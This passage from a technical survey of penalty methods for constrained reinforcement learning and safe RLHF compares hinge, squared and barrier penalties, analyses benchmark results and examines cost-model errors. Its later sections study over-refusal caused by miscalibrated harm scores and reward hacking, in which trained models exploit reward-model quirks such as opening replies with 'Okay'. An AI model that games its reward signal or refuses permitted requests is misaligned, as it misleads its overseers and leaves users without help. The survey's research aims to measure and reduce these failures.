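A common alternative is to square the excess, so the objective becomes R(π) − ρ max(0, C(π) − d)². In the example, each extra unit of harm above the limit brings 6 units of helpfulness. If the excess is e, the penalty rises at a rate of 2ρe per unit of harm, which balances the gain in helpfulness when e = 3/ρ.

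| Weight ρ | Average harm (limit 0.05) | Share of careful answers |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.10 | 100% |
| 100 | 0.08 | 80% |
| 300 | 0.06 | 60% |
| 3,000 | 0.051 | 51% |

Making the weight ten times larger makes the excess ten times smaller, but no finite weight removes it. Logarithmic barriers, another common choice, push harm lower than the constraint requires. Adding 0.06 × log(0.05 − C) to the reward in this example gives an average harm of 0.04, below the limit of 0.05, because the barrier lowers the score more and more steeply as the policy approaches the limit.

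The hinge and squared penalties behave differently because their slopes differ at the limit. The squared penalty is flat there and reaches the required slope of 6 only after the policy exceeds the limit. The hinge has a kink at the limit, where its slope jumps from zero to κ. From the kink, reducing harm loses 6 units of helpfulness per unit of harm without lowering the penalty, while increasing harm gains 6 units of helpfulness but adds κ to the penalty. Both changes make the objective worse for any κ above 6, so the developer doesn't have to match the multiplier exactly.

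The same reasoning applies to penalties that combine the linear and squared shapes. Gao and colleagues use a weighted mix of the excess and its square, and their general theorem takes the overall weight to infinity. But a finite weight is enough if the mix always includes some of the linear part, because the penalty's slope just above the limit only has to exceed the multiplier. The squared part then penalizes large violations more heavily than a plain hinge would.

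### What the kink costs

The theorem allows a very large weight, but the jump in slope then makes training less steady. Suppose gradient training adjusts the share of careful answers directly, with a step size of 0.01 and κ = 100. Below the limit, each step raises the share by 0.6 percentage points. One step over the limit lowers it by 9.4 points, and recovering takes about sixteen steps. At κ = 7, the drop is only 0.1 points.

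Another problem is that estimating the average harm from a small batch makes the average penalty positive even for a policy exactly at the limit. That policy's batch average is sometimes above the limit and sometimes below it, but the hinge counts only the times it is above.

In the extreme case, each batch contains a single response. A careful answer is 0.05 over the limit, so it receives a fixed penalty of 0.05κ, while a refusal receives none. The even mix is therefore no longer the unique optimum at any weight. When κ is below 12, the best policy always gives the careful answer, and when κ is above 12, it always refuses. A developer who applies the hinge to each response instead of to an average creates the same objective.

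Larger batches reduce the error roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of their size, so a hundred times as many responses would make it about ten times smaller. If training maximises the average penalised score over batches of 100 responses, the average harm is about 0.055 at a weight of 7 and about 0.042 at a weight of 100, and only a weight near 12 gives 0.05.

Smoothing the kink steadies the training gradient but makes the penalty inexact. Gao and colleagues replace the excess x with log(1 + eˣ), which bends gradually around the limit. Its slope at the limit is one half, so the constrained optimum is stationary only if the weight is twice the multiplier. With a larger weight, the policy stops short of the limit. The slope inside the limit never reaches zero, so raising the weight further keeps pushing the policy towards less harm and less reward.

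### Paying the policy to stay below the limit

*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) extends the penalty below the limit. Its method, IP3O, applies a hinge penalty when the excess harm x is positive and uses α(exp(x/α) − 1) when x is negative, which gives the policy a bonus for staying below the limit. The bonus grows as the policy moves further below the limit but levels off at α times the weight, so further caution eventually adds almost nothing to it.

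They claim that the solution stays the same if the weight is at least the multiplier. In the three-response example with α = 0.1, it does not:

| Weight | Best policy | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6, down to 0.43 | Always careful | 0.1 |
| 6 | Anything from the even mix to always careful | 0.05 to 0.1 |
| 7 | Careful about 35% of the time | about 0.035 |
| 10 or more | Always refuse | 0 |

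No weight makes the even mix the only best policy. The proof goes wrong for policies just inside the limit, where the bonus for reducing harm is almost κ per unit, more than the λ* the argument allows for. Hazra and colleagues concede in their appendix that the cost term still changes the policy below the limit and restricts the achievable reward. They propose cutting off the bonus beyond a certain point, and they bound the resulting error, though they didn't need the cut-off in their own experiments.

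A method that moves the solution may still be useful, for example to a developer who expects noisy estimates and wants a margin below the limit. The bonus provides a margin, but the size of the margin depends on the weight and the unknown multiplier. The developer could set it more directly by lowering the limit and using a hinge.

### Neural-network policies

The exactness proof compares scores, so it holds however the parameters represent a policy, provided the available policies leave no duality gap. If a network can't represent some policies, there may be a gap, and then a weight just above the multiplier may not be enough to recover the constrained solution.

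In the cosine example, where sin x is limited to 0.5, the constrained solution still has a loss of 0.87 under a hinge penalty, while x = π/2 has a loss of 0.5κ. The constrained solution is best only if κ is above 1.73, three times the multiplier of 0.58. The hinge penalty still improves on the fixed weighted penalty, which fails here at every weight.

Training can miss the constrained solution even when the weight is large enough. Near π/2 the sine barely changes, so the penalty has almost no slope, while the cosine still falls. With κ = 10, a run that starts above x ≈ 1.47 moves to π/2 and stays there, where the sine is twice the limit. Likewise, a softmax model that always gives the full answer will keep doing so whatever the weight.

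Practical methods also solve the problem in steps. P3O builds on PPO, which improves a policy through small updates using samples from the current version. Each update is a new approximate problem with its own multiplier, and κ has to exceed all of them for the penalty to be exact. The samples come from situations the old policy reached, but the new policy may reach different ones. Zhang and colleagues prove that the worst-case error from this mismatch grows in proportion to κ and to the number of limits, so an unnecessarily large κ can make the approximation worse.

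Stronger guarantees exist for finite environments. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, study agents that try to visit states and actions as evenly as possible within a limit. Their problem is not convex in the policy's parameters, but it is convex in the visit frequencies. They use this convexity to prove that gradient training with a squared penalty brings the final policy close to the best permitted one, with only a small violation of the limit. The penalty doesn't have to be exact, because the guarantee allows a small error, and the penalty's smoothness makes the convergence proof possible. They assume only that some policy meets the limit, even if only barely. The theory does not extend to the continuous control tasks in their experiments or to the large networks that developers usually train.

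### P3O on its original benchmarks

A run that reached the constrained optimum would finish with its cost at the limit whenever a looser limit would allow more reward. No other method that stayed within the limit would get more reward. Benchmarks can test both predictions.

Zhang and colleagues compared P3O with three established methods. CPO approximates the constrained problem at every update, PPO-Lagrangian adapts a multiplier, and FOCOPS solves for an ideal policy and then fits the network to it. In AntCircle, a four-legged robot earns reward for moving around a wide circle but must stay within a narrower safe region. In PointGather, an agent collects apples and must avoid bombs. The table gives averages over five runs.

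| Method | AntCircle reward | AntCircle cost (limit 50) | PointGather reward | PointGather cost (limit 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 253.9 | 46.2 | 4.57 | 0.51 |
| CPO | 214.5 | 57.7 | 3.11 | 0.73 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 189.8 | 27.7 | 3.49 | 0.48 |
| FOCOPS | 232.1 | 34.5 | 3.14 | 0.51 |

These results fit the theorem fairly well. P3O finished close to both limits and earned the most reward. Its average cost on PointGather was slightly above the limit, but the margin of error was ten times the excess. On AntCircle, its cost also followed the limit when the limit changed.

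They report stable results over a wide range of weights. This matches the prediction that the exact weight is unimportant above the threshold, but part of the stability comes from rescaling the reward and cost signals to a standard size. Without rescaling, a suitable weight would vary from task to task. They also offer a version that gradually raises the weight to a maximum.

A navigation task set separate limits on collisions with hazards and with pillars. When the loss penalised only one kind of collision, the agent stayed within that limit but exceeded the other. With both penalties, it stayed within both limits and earned less reward, as expected when it has less freedom.

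### Central Path PPO and a less favourable test

Milosevic and colleagues argue that reaching the cost limit early can trap a policy in a poor local optimum. Their method, Central Path PPO, lets each update raise the average cost by only a fraction of the gap between it and the limit. With their setting of 5 percent and a limit of 25, an agent whose average cost is 5 can add at most 1 in the next update, and one at 24 can add at most 0.05. A hinge penalty enforces this temporary limit. If the agent is already over the real limit, the method reduces to P3O. The theorem then applies to each update rather than to the whole run.

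They used eight simulated tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a benchmark in which robots must limit their speed or avoid hazards. They compared Central Path PPO with six constrained methods and ordinary PPO, over five runs each. The table gives the reward, with the cost in brackets. The last column shows the highest average reward among methods whose average cost was below 25. C-TRPO is an earlier method of theirs that keeps each update within the limit, and CPPO-PID uses the controller that Stooke and colleagues proposed.

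| Task | P3O | Central Path PPO | Highest reward within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,122 (21.2) | 3,043 (15.0) | 3,122, P3O |
| HalfCheetah | 3,020 (27.0) | 2,458 (13.3) | 3,033, PPO-Lagrangian |
| Humanoid | 5,492 (4.2) | 5,389 (1.2) | 5,877, CPPO-PID |
| Hopper | 1,633 (14.6) | 1,674 (9.9) | 1,674, Central Path PPO |
| CarButton | 0.2 (40.9) | 2.3 (53.4) | −1.2, CPPO-PID |
| PointGoal | 5.7 (17.1) | 23.8 (37.9) | 19.3, C-TRPO |
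| RacecarCircle | 0.9 (13.1) | 25.9 (5.0) | 29.8, CPO |
| PointPush | 0.7 (14.1) | 4.5 (20.2) | 4.5, Central Path PPO |

P3O looks much worse here than in its original tests. On RacecarCircle it earned 0.9 while using about half its allowance, whereas CPO earned 29.8 within the same limit. An optimal policy for the penalised objective would have earned at least as much as CPO, so P3O evidently did not reach the optimum. On CarButton it exceeded the limit and earned almost nothing. Neither result contradicts the theorem, which describes the optimum but does not guarantee that training will reach it.

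Central Path PPO did far better on RacecarCircle, which supports the idea that approaching the limit cautiously avoids poor local optima. It earned more reward than P3O on five tasks and less on three. But its average cost was more than double the limit on CarButton and about 50 percent over it on PointGoal. The paper's headline comparison uses the interquartile mean, which discards the highest and lowest quarters of the results. CarButton and PointGoal are a quarter of the eight tasks, so the interquartile mean may leave out most of the runs with large violations.

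Another baseline, P2BPO, uses a smoothed hinge without an adjustable weight. It finished over the limit on five of the eight tasks, with a cost of 125 on CarButton. Milosevic and colleagues suspect the missing weight is responsible. That would fit the theory, since a penalty whose slope stays below the multiplier cannot hold a policy at the limit.

### Methods that reshape the hinge

Gao and colleagues tested their exterior penalty method, EPO, on eight tasks against P3O and four other methods, with three runs each. They report that it met the limits faster than the others on navigation tasks, where untrained agents start over the limit. PPO-Lagrangian earned more reward on HalfCheetah and Humanoid, but its cost fluctuated widely. In a separate test on PointGoal, the mixture of linear and squared penalties did better than either alone, and training was steadier with the smoothed penalty than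 with the kinked one.

A later comparison by Belouadah and colleagues suggests that the smoothing can keep EPO further below the cost limit than necessary, which lowers its reward. They ran EPO on nine tasks with a limit of 25. On the five tasks where a robot had to control its speed, it finished with average costs between 10.9 and 19.2. On Ant, it earned a reward of 2,755 with a cost of 13.9, while their own method, CSPO, earned 3,232 with a cost of 24.5. One would expect this from a penalty that keeps pushing the cost down once it is below the limit. On the four navigation tasks, though, EPO finished close to the limit, with costs between 24.2 and 25.2.

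Hazra and colleagues compared IP3O with eight constrained methods and ordinary PPO on tasks from three benchmark suites. They report that IP3O had the fewest violations overall on two suites and slightly more than the best method on the third, Safety Gymnasium. There they used a small α of 0.1, and the agents often broke the limit but earned much more reward on some tasks.

They saw the same pattern on HalfCheetah and Humanoid, where reducing α from 0.5 to 0.1 raised both reward and violations. As α shrinks, their penalty approaches an ordinary hinge, so these results suggest that a hinge leaves too little margin for noisy training. Their settings allow 5,000 steps per training round, and a Safety Gymnasium episode lasts 1,000 steps, so each estimate of the average cost there comes from about five episodes.

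### Combining a squared hinge with a multiplier

CSPO pairs its squared hinge penalty with an adaptive multiplier. It adjusts the weight of the squared term according to how sensitive the cost is to the policy's parameters. When the cost is more sensitive, the correction is gentler and less likely to overshoot.

Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with eleven methods. CSPO's average cost was within the limit on all nine tasks, and its reward was the highest among the methods that stayed within the limit on all four navigation tasks. On HalfCheetah, FOCOPS also stayed within the limit and had a higher reward than CSPO (2,871 against 2,008). On Hopper, CSPO had a reward of 1,692 at a cost of 7.1, while P3O had a reward of 1,255 at a cost of 24.4. P3O finished at the limit with a much worse policy, so finishing at the limit does not by itself show that a run has found the constrained optimum.

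They also measured how many training rounds each method needed to get back within the limit after breaking it. The table gives averages for four of the tasks and includes APPO, an augmented Lagrangian method closely related to CSPO.

| Task | CSPO | APPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 3.1 | 4.1 | 7.1 |
| CarButton | 4.5 | 5.0 | 11.8 |
| HalfCheetah | 8.2 | 3.2 | 26.3 |
| Hopper | 2.3 | 3.0 | 20.7 |

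CSPO recovered faster than PPO-Lagrangian on all nine tasks and faster than APPO on six, but it did not always have fewer violations of the limit. On PointButton it averaged 104, compared with 83 for PPO-Lagrangian. Across the nine tasks, CSPO's average ranged from 13 on Hopper to 123 on Ant. A developer who stops training at an arbitrary moment could therefore get a policy that breaks the limit, even if the method's average over the last hundred rounds is within it.

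## Safety limits in reinforcement learning from human feedback

In the robot benchmarks, the simulator records every collision, so the safety measurement is exact. Nothing similar measures harm when a language model answers a question, so developers train a second model to imitate people's judgments of harm. Any safety limit applies to that model's scores.

### Separate models for help and harm

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, starts with people comparing two responses to the same prompt. A reward model learns to score the preferred response higher. Under the usual Bradley-Terry formula, a response that scores one point more than another should win 73 percent of comparisons. Training then pushes the language model toward high-scoring responses, with a KL penalty that grows as it moves away from the reference model, usually the version it started from.

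A single preference between a helpful but risky response and a safe but useless one mixes judgments of helpfulness and harm. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separates these judgments by training a reward model on comparisons of helpfulness and a cost model on comparisons of harm. The cost model also learns from labels that mark each response as safe or unsafe, so that a score above zero means unsafe. Training then maximises the language model's average reward subject to a limit on its average cost, using an adaptive multiplier to weight cost against reward.

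*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method beyond text, writes the multiplier's update as

ln λ ← ln λ + αλJ,

where α is a step size and J is the average cost minus the limit, estimated from a moving average of recent scores. The logarithm keeps the multiplier positive but makes its steps uneven. With α = 0.1 and an excess of 0.05, a multiplier of 1 rises by 0.005, while a multiplier of 6 rises by 0.18.

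Dai and colleagues also change the problem itself by subtracting half of the KL penalty from the reward and adding the other half to the cost. They then divide the combined objective by 1 + λ, where λ is the multiplier on the cost. Relative to the reward, the KL penalty has (1 + λ)/2 times its nominal weight, or five times when λ is 9. A stricter safety limit raises λ, so it also keeps the model closer to the reference model.

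### Averaging before or after the hinge

A developer who replaces the multiplier with a hinge penalty can average the harm first and penalise the excess, or penalise each response's excess and then average the penalties. In the three-response example with a limit of 0.05, the two versions have different optimal policies:

| Weight | Hinge on the average harm | Hinge on each response's harm |
|---|---|---|
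| Below 0.43 | Always the full answer | Always the full answer |
| 0.43 to 6 | Always careful | Always careful |
| 6 to 12 | Half careful, half refuse | Always careful |
| Above 12 | Half careful, half refuse | Always refuse |

The last column matches the earlier case of batches with a single response, where no weight made the even mix the only best policy.

The hinge on each response is an exact penalty for a different problem, in which every response must have a harm of at most 0.05. Only refusal meets that limit, and refusal is optimal at any weight above 12. At weights between 0.43 and 12, the optimal policy always gives an answer with a harm of 0.1, which breaks both limits.

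### A limit on every response

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, argue for applying the safety limit to each response rather than to the average, because an average limit allows what they call "safety compensation". If one response has a cost of −10 and another has 5, the average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero even though the second response is unsafe.

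RePO splits each batch into safe responses, whose cost is at most zero, and unsafe ones, whose cost is above zero. It trains the model on reward alone for the safe responses, and on reward minus a weight times the cost for the unsafe ones. The weight grows with the average excess cost, up to a cap, and never falls. The experiments used the reward and cost models released by Dai and colleagues, and compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which learns directly from preference data.

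| Starting model | Method | Average cost (limit 0) | Safe by the cost model (%) | Safe by GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0 | 23.7 |
| | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6 | 51.2 |
| | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7 | 59.5 |
| | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1 | 72.0 |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.6 | 22.0 |
| | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7 | 45.9 |
| | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7 | 25.0 |
| | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5 | 68.6 |

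Safe RLHF kept the average cost well below its limit, yet by the cost model's scores, 9.4 percent of Alpaca-7B's responses and 23.3 percent of Llama3.2-3B's were still unsafe. The unsafe rates were much higher when GPT-4o was the judge, although mostly on a different and more hostile set of prompts. Peng and colleagues also counted unsafe responses during training and found that, near the end of fine-tuning, about a third of each batch was still unsafe under Safe RLHF, compared with a handful of responses under RePO. Once the average cost meets the limit, the multiplier stops rising, even if many responses are still unsafe.

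The comparison doesn't cleanly test where the limit should apply, because RePO's models also met the average limit and earned more reward. On Alpaca-7B, RePO raised the average reward by 1.01, while Safe RLHF lowered it by 0.71. Ignoring the KL penalty, the Safe RLHF model therefore can't have been the constrained optimum of its own problem. Part of RePO's advantage may come from better training, or from a penalty weight that only goes up.

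RePO doesn't fully solve the problem it addresses either. In its equivalence theorem, the penalty weight can grow without bound, but the algorithm caps it at 15 for Alpaca-7B and 80 for Llama3.2-3B. With a KL penalty, no finite weight on the safety penalty removes unsafe responses completely. In the three-response example, suppose the KL penalty has a weight of 0.1 and the reference model gives each response a third of the time. With a hinge penalty of weight 20 on each response, the trained model still gives careful answers 1.8 percent of the time, although each one breaks the limit.

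### A fixed hinge on the average

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) apply the hinge to the average cost of each batch, with a fixed weight instead of a multiplier. They also replace the cost model with one that learns only from safe and unsafe labels, on 2,500 prompts with responses, and estimates the probability that a response is unsafe.

A limit on the average of those probabilities still lets safe responses offset unsafe ones. With a limit of 0.4, a model could give a certainly unsafe response to 40 percent of prompts and harmless responses to the rest. The published settings list limits of −0.4 and −0.5, which no average of probabilities can meet. Taken literally, these limits would keep the hinge permanently active and turn it into a fixed weighted penalty. The minus sign is probably a convention in the code, since Pandit and colleagues treat costs below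 0.5 as safe elsewhere.

The researchers trained four models to separate the effect of the penalty from that of the cost model. Human reviewers then judged the models' responses to prompts from the researchers' own dataset and to 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a public set of requests for harmful content. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Cost model | Penalty | Safe, own prompts | Safe, JailbreakBench | Safe and helpful, JailbreakBench |
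|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adaptive multiplier | 64.0 | 57.0 | 47.0 |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed hinge | 70.3 | 67.5 | 62.5 |
| New | Adaptive multiplier | 75.3 | 71.0 | 64.5 |
| New | Fixed hinge | 93.6 | 91.5 | 85.5 |

The new cost model helped more than the new penalty on both sets of prompts, and the two together helped more than the sum of their separate gains. WildGuard, an outside safety classifier, ranked the four models in the same order on JailbreakBench. In theory, though, a hinge penalty with enough weight has the same constrained optimum as a correct multiplier. The hinge's gain must therefore come from the training process or from a penalty that was effectively stricter. The two cost models also use different scales, so the same weight does not make the penalty equally strict for both.

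When the trained model is in use, Pandit and colleagues apply the hinge penalty to each response instead of to the average. The model writes ten candidates, and the system picks the one with the highest reward after subtracting the penalty. They justify the change by noting that the average of the penalties is never lower than the penalty on the average, so penalizing each response errs towards caution. An expert judged 76 of 80 responses chosen this way to be safe, compared with 49 of 80 when Safe RLHF's model wrote the candidates.

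### How much weight the guarantee needs

The guarantee in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* limits how far the optimal policy can exceed the limit. To derive such a bound, let π̂ be the best policy under a hinge penalty with weight κ, let e be its excess cost, and let π* be the constrained optimum. Since π* pays no penalty and π̂ scores at least as well,

R(π̂) − κe ≥ R(π*), so e ≤ (R(π̂) − R(π*)) / κ.

The excess is at most the reward gap divided by the weight. This bound holds even if the problem is not convex and no policy stays strictly within the limit, but it is weaker than the exactness result, which rules out any excess once the weight is above the multiplier.

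If every reward lies between −R_max and R_max, the gap can be as large as 2R_max, so keeping the excess below ε takes a weight of 2R_max/ε. Pandit and colleagues give half that weight, R_max/ε, because their proof assumes that the constrained optimum's average reward is at least zero. That isn't guaranteed for a reward model, which is trained only on differences between scores, so its zero point is arbitrary.

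A small example shows that the stated constant is too small. Suppose refusing has a reward of −1 and no cost, answering has a reward of 1 and a cost of 0.15, and the cost limit is zero. For ε = 0.1, the stated rule gives a weight of 10. Answering then scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which is higher than the −1 for refusing, so the optimal policy answers and exceeds the limit by 0.15, which is more than ε. With the corrected weight of 20, answering scores 1 − 3 = −2, so the optimal policy refuses and stays within the limit.

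Pandit and colleagues trained with a weight of 20, far less than either version of the formula would require, and clipped scores at 50. If 50 is R_max, keeping the excess below 0.1 takes a weight of 500 by their formula and 1,000 by the corrected one. At a weight of 20, the two formulas guarantee an excess of at most 2.5 and 5, but these bounds are uninformative because the cost can't exceed 1. Actual rewards probably cover a much narrower range, but the reward gap would have to be below 2 for a weight of 20 to keep the excess under 0.1. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge using a moderate weight in practice and rely on experiments to justify it.

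In those experiments, a weight that varied between 3 and 10 brought nearly half of the unsafe responses to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) below the threshold. A fixed weight of 30 made every response safe as measured by the cost model, but left many of them with low rewards. The two weights differed both in size and in whether they varied, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either difference.

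An exact hinge on the true average would not cause the loss of reward at a weight of 30, but small batches may explain it. The published settings put four prompts on each processor at a time. If the code averages over only those four, the penalty behaves partly like a hinge on each response. In the three-response example with batches of four, the best share of careful answers is about 36 percent at a weight of 20 and 29 percent at a weight of 30, compared with 50 percent at both weights when the hinge applies to the true average.

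### When the cost model is wrong

Whichever penalty a developer uses, it can preserve only the optimum for measured cost, which may differ from the optimum for true harm. Suppose the careful answer warns about a dangerous chemical, and the cost model scores it 0.4 instead of 0.1 because it contains the chemical's name. With an average limit of 0.05, the best policy gives the careful answer one time in eight and refuses otherwise. The scoring error reduces helpfulness from 0.4 to 0.175, while the true harm is a quarter of what the limit allows. An exact penalty produces the same over-refusal.

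The measured cost does not show when a model has become unhelpful by refusing to answer. In conference slides on *Safe RLHF* (2024), Dai and colleagues acknowledge that such a model can still count as safe.

Pandit and colleagues give examples of such errors by Safe RLHF's cost model. In one, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the response explains that it takes a lockpick and suggests a locksmith. The cost model scores this response 0.80, which counts as unsafe. It also gives 0.70 to a refusal that calls social engineering "dangerous and unethical". If refusals are penalised too, refusing may no longer bring the average cost within the limit, and an adaptive multiplier would then keep rising.

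On 1,000 examples from Safe RLHF's own test data, its cost model flagged all 534 unsafe responses but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. The new cost model, trained on the same data for this test, missed 8 unsafe responses and flagged 22 safe ones.

Pandit and colleagues blame the comparisons used to train the cost model. When annotators compare two safe responses, the loss raises the cost of the slightly riskier one, while its "safe" label lowers it. Five responses give ten comparisons but only five labels. In their example, the safer response has a cost of −0.9, and two comparisons per label are enough to raise the riskier response's cost to about 0.1, which counts as unsafe.

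That imbalance depends on how many labels we count for each comparison. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) uses a loss with a label for each of the two responses in a comparison, so the number of labels grows with the number of comparisons. With one label per comparison, the same calculation gives the riskier response a cost of −0.45, which is still safe.

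Other results also suggest the ranking loss is not the main cause. Peng and colleagues trained a cost model on the same kind of data, with comparisons and labels, that correctly classified 86 percent of test responses as safe or unsafe. They also found that Safe RLHF's cost model rated 90.6 percent of its language model's responses safe, whereas Pandit and colleagues found 9.4 percent. The prompts differed, but a gap this large suggests the two groups applied the cost model or its threshold differently.

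The flawed cost model also did not cause much over-refusal in practice. XSTest is a benchmark with 250 harmless prompts that contain alarming words and 200 harmful ones. Human reviewers judged that Safe RLHF's language model handled 221 of the harmless prompts correctly, compared with 225 for the new model. Safe RLHF's cost model accepted only 18 of those answers.

One possible reason is that a cost model that overestimates the harm of every response by the same amount only makes the limit stricter and does not favor refusals. Over-refusal requires the cost model to overestimate the harm of useful answers more than that of refusals.

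Over-refusal can also come from the labels. Pandit and colleagues label a response unsafe if it could help someone do harm, whatever the user's purpose. One prompt asks how citizens in a dystopian story could get information past surveillance, and the response suggests secret codes, hidden messages in art and messages in bottles. Their reviewers labelled the response unsafe, and their cost model scored it 0.994. The cost model had learned the labelling rule correctly, so a more accurate model would also penalise this response.

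Underestimates of harm are harder to see. If the cost model scored the careful answer 0.02 instead of 0.1, a model that always gave that answer would satisfy the limit while causing twice the permitted harm. Training tends to steer the model toward such errors, because a harmful response keeps its full reward when the cost model misses the harm.

### Finding the multiplier

Even with a perfect cost model, an adaptive multiplier can fail to settle. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) illustrates this with a class of simple games. In the simplest case, one player adjusts x to maximise xy while the other adjusts y to minimise it, and the solution is x = y = 0. If both take gradient steps of size 0.1, they move about half a percent further from the solution each round, and after 1,000 rounds they are roughly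 145 times as far away as when they started.

Their remedy is to take a trial step, use it to predict the next gradient, and base the real step on that prediction. They prove that the final policy then converges to the constrained optimum if the policy can be any distribution over responses. For a neural network, they prove convergence only to a neighbourhood of the optimum. The size of that neighbourhood depends on estimation errors and on what the network can represent.

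*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the KL penalty makes the right multiplier easier to find. Without the penalty, the best policy in the three-response example jumps from always careful to always refusing when the multiplier passes 6. With the same KL penalty and reference model as before, careful answers make up 73 percent of responses at a multiplier of 5, 50 percent at 6 and 27 percent at 7. The correct multiplier therefore selects the correct policy instead of leaving several policies tied for best.

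Chittepu and colleagues prove that the average cost of the best policy never rises as the multiplier increases, so a binary search can find the right value. They estimate the multiplier from a small set of prompts and use it to score the language model's candidate responses, without retraining the model. As with any average limit, the estimate may be wrong for users whose prompts are riskier than those in the set.

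*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats a constrained problem as training against an opponent who picks the worst multiplier from a bounded range. This version is equivalent to the original problem if the range includes a correct multiplier and some policy stays strictly within the limits. With a single limit and a range from 0 to κ, the opponent picks κ whenever the policy exceeds the limit and 0 whenever it stays below, so the constraint term is exactly a hinge penalty of weight κ.

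Liu and colleagues prove that their simpler algorithm converges to a stationary point if the objective is strongly concave in the opponent's choice. The ordinary Lagrangian is linear in the multiplier, so it doesn't meet that condition by itself. They warn that the algorithm can cycle when that condition isn't met, and they propose another that adds stabilising terms.

### Limits on the mix of answers

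Some requirements concern the mix of responses rather than their average cost. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) fine-tuned models towards one side of cultural disagreements, such as individualism against collectivism. The trained side came to dominate the models' default answers, and the models became worse at giving the other side's answer when asked. To counter the narrow defaults, Dierking et al. propose maximising reward while keeping the share of each perspective close to a target.

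A safety term can penalise the KL divergence between the model's mix of perspectives and a target mix, in addition to the usual KL penalty. At any finite weight on this term, the best policy is a compromise between the target and the mix that ordinary RLHF would produce. Suppose ordinary RLHF would give one perspective 90 percent of the time and the target is 50 percent. The model will give that perspective 75 percent of the time if the two penalties have equal weight, about 55 percent if the safety term has nine times the weight of the usual penalty, and exactly 50 percent only if the safety term's weight is infinite.

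The cause is the same as with squared penalties, because a KL penalty is also flat at its target. A penalty proportional to the absolute difference from 50 percent has a kink there, so it would work at a finite weight. In this example, that weight would have to be more than ln 9 ≈ 2.2 times the weight of the usual KL penalty. If the developer accepts a small deviation from the target, the smooth penalty also works at a finite weight, but the right weight can differ from prompt to prompt.

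Here too, a limit can apply to an average or to each case. The theory sets a target for each prompt, whereas the practical method of Dierking and colleagues sets one for the pooled responses to all relevant prompts. A model could meet a pooled target of 50 percent by always taking one side on half of the prompts and the other side on the rest. They consider the pooled target arguably more natural, because it does not require the model to change its stance when someone repeats a question. In two preliminary tests, the method moved the mix of responses closer to its target while the model learned to favour one side of a different question.

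### Penalties written during training

All of these methods require the developer to know what to penalise before training starts. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes Dynalize, a method in which a language model writes the penalties as training goes on. The penalties target habits that a reward model scores too highly.

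Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses with their reward scores. It looks for undesirable patterns in the responses that training is reinforcing and can add one penalty to a list. A smaller model checks every response against the list, and each match subtracts 0.5 from the reward. The system removes a penalty once none of the sampled responses triggers it.

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on counselling conversations and, separately, on short stories. They measured quality with benchmarks not used in training.

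| Task | Reward | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score | Reward model's score late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| | With Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Stories | Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| | With Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

When training used the reward model alone, the reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark score fell. By the end, about 60 percent of counselling replies opened with "Okay", up from almost none, and nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. With Dynalize, openings with "Okay" increased just as fast until a penalty for them was added. Dynalize scored lower on the reward model but higher on the benchmarks, so it moved the optimum in a useful direction.

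Opening a reply with "Okay" is harmless, as Baldo and colleagues note, and becomes a problem only when most replies do it. The natural requirement is therefore a limit on the share of such replies, but Dynalize penalises each one by 0.5. If the opening adds less than that to the reward model's score, the best policy drops it entirely, apart from the effect of the KL penalty. If it adds more, Dynalize's penalty is too small to stop it. A hinge on the share of replies that open this way could allow some of them.

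Because the list of penalties changes, training also has no fixed objective. When the system removes a penalty, the reward model's original preference applies again, and the penalized behavior can return until the language model next detects it.

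## How a penalty for leaving the reference model moves the optimum

Reinforcement learning on a language model usually includes a KL penalty for leaving the reference model, whether or not the developer also sets a limit on harm. Unlike a hinge penalty, which is zero up to a threshold, the KL penalty is positive for any departure, so it moves the optimum unless the reference model already gives only the best responses.

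For a single prompt, the objective is the average reward minus β KL(π‖π_ref), where

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))

and the sum covers every response y. This quantity is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. Training code can only estimate it from samples, which causes problems of its own, but the optimum of the exact objective has a simple formula.

### The optimum in closed form

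The optimal policy is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels π_ref and leaves

β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*).

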